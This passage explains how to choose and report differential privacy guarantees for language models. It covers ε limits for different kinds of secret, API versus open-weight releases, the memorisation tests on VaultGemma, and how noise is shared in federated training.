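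The researchers also calculated the largest ε that keeps an attacker's advantage below 0.05, meaning the attack closes less than 5% of the gap between the baseline and certainty. The table gives this ε for the most easily guessed example of each kind of secret, with δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Secret in the training text | Largest ε |
|---|---|
| Nine random digits | 17.8 |
| A name in an email, given the surrounding text | 2.37 |
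| A nine-digit password chosen by a person | 0.25 |

The values differ widely because many people choose the same passwords. At ε = 1, the limit on the advantage is 0.24 for the most common password and far below 0.05 for a typical one. Auditors often test language models with random digits, which are the easiest of these secrets to protect. A model that passes such a test can still offer little protection to someone whose password is 123456789.

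### What to put in the privacy statement

The guarantee from Kaissis and colleagues, which assumes limits on the attacker's knowledge, weakens as soon as the attacker obtains the target record. The guarantees against a specific goal still hold if someone steals the model's weights or all the other records, but they do not cover an attacker who has a different goal or starts with a better guess than the developer assumed.

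Kulynych and colleagues warn of "baseline gaming", in which a developer makes the risk look small by assuming an unrealistically ignorant attacker. Swanberg and colleagues also warn against treating their limits as a general excuse for weaker protection.

Kaissis and colleagues suggest a certificate that gives both the risk under the full worst-case assumptions and the risk from the attacker the developer considers realistic. Readers who doubt the second figure can then rely on the first. This works only if the first figure gives a meaningful guarantee, which a worst-case ε of 20 does not.

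Official guidance also discourages judging a system by a single number. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), published by NIST as SP 800-226, arranges the factors an evaluator should consider in a pyramid and describes common mistakes developers make when putting the mathematics into practice. It gives the example of a software vendor who promises that nobody can re-identify a person in a database. Differential privacy only limits this risk, so it does not support that promise. The vendor could instead state ε, δ, the unit of protection, who sees the raw data and what the attacker may know.

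### A model behind an API

The case for assuming a weaker adversary is strongest when users see only a model's answers. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes a mismatch between DP-SGD, which protects against someone who holds the parameters, and deployed language models, which expose only their outputs. The provider of such a model can also respond if a better attack appears.

None of this lets the provider prove a smaller ε, and someone may steal the weights. A limit on a specific attack goal is more useful here than assuming that the weights will stay secret, because the limit would still hold if they were stolen.

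For example, *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) fine-tunes a code-completion model on private code, which may contain access keys. If a key is at least as hard to guess as nine random digits, an ε of 17.8 is enough to protect a single copy. If the key appears in ten files and the guarantee covers only one file, ε has to be about 1.8 (ignoring the growth in δ). Passwords that programmers chose themselves need much stronger protection.

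The provider also has to say which data the guarantee covers. Private fine-tuning does not protect the base model's training data, and Google's report on VaultGemma warns that calling such a model private can create a false sense of security.

### A model with open weights

The argument for guarding against a strong adversary applies in full when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer cannot predict who will download the model or what they will want from it. Kulynych and colleagues recommend that public releases use the limit that holds for every baseline.

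VaultGemma follows this approach, with ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ against an adversary who sees every step. Its weak point is that the guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than whole documents. The training program splits long documents across several sequences and packs short ones together. It can also sample the same document up to seven times, although for most sources it does so fewer than three times. If seven copies of a short document end up in seven sequences, the guarantee for the whole document weakens to ε = 14, with δ of about 0.00002.

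Google detected no memorisation in a random sample of about a million training passages. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that a random sample consists mostly of passages that occur once, which models rarely memorise anyway. They tested 14,460 passages that each occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text.

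| Model | Passages completed exactly |
|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 10.7% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 10.9% |
| Gemma, 7 billion | 13.6% |

With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%. Some of these passages may have been predictable, but one was the second half of a SHA1 hash, a random-looking string that no model could guess. The researchers also asked for contact details in 200 short prompts, and two of the answers matched real people. They don't treat this as proof of memorisation, because they could not search the training data.

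These results are compatible with the guarantee, which offers little protection for text that occurs many times. Assuming a weaker or stronger adversary would not have changed them, because the passages came out in response to ordinary queries, without any use of the weights. To protect those passages, Google would have had to remove duplicates or choose a larger unit. The announcement says that protecting each user would be better where the data clearly belongs to particular users, which is seldom true of web text.

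### Federated training

In federated training, real participants can act as the strong adversary because they see the shared parameters as training proceeds and choose their own updates. Cherubin and colleagues name federated training as a setting where the assumption that the adversary sees intermediate parameters may hold. The guarantee from Kaissis and colleagues does not apply here, because it requires the data and settings to stay fixed from the start. A limit on the adversary's success at a specific goal can still apply.

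The participants also have to decide who adds the noise. *A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) distinguishes central, local and distributed models, which differ in whom they trust with the raw data. In the central model, a trusted server adds the noise. In the local model, each participant trusts nobody and adds enough noise to protect their own update. With 10,000 participants, the sum of the updates then contains √10,000 = 100 times as much noise as a trusted server would add.

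A distributed arrangement can avoid most of this loss. Each of the 10,000 participants adds a hundredth of the noise that a trusted server would, and a cryptographic method reveals only the sum. The total noise is the same as in the central model.

Here, protection depends on how many participants the adversary controls, because the adversary knows the noise those participants added and can subtract it. If the adversary controls half of them, 71% of the planned noise remains, and the honest participants can compensate by each adding 41% more. If the adversary controls everyone except the target, only the target's own share remains, which is a hundredth of the planned noise. Protecting against that adversary would require every participant to add the full amount, so the total noise would be as large as in the local model. A trusted server can protect against the same adversary without extra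 noise.
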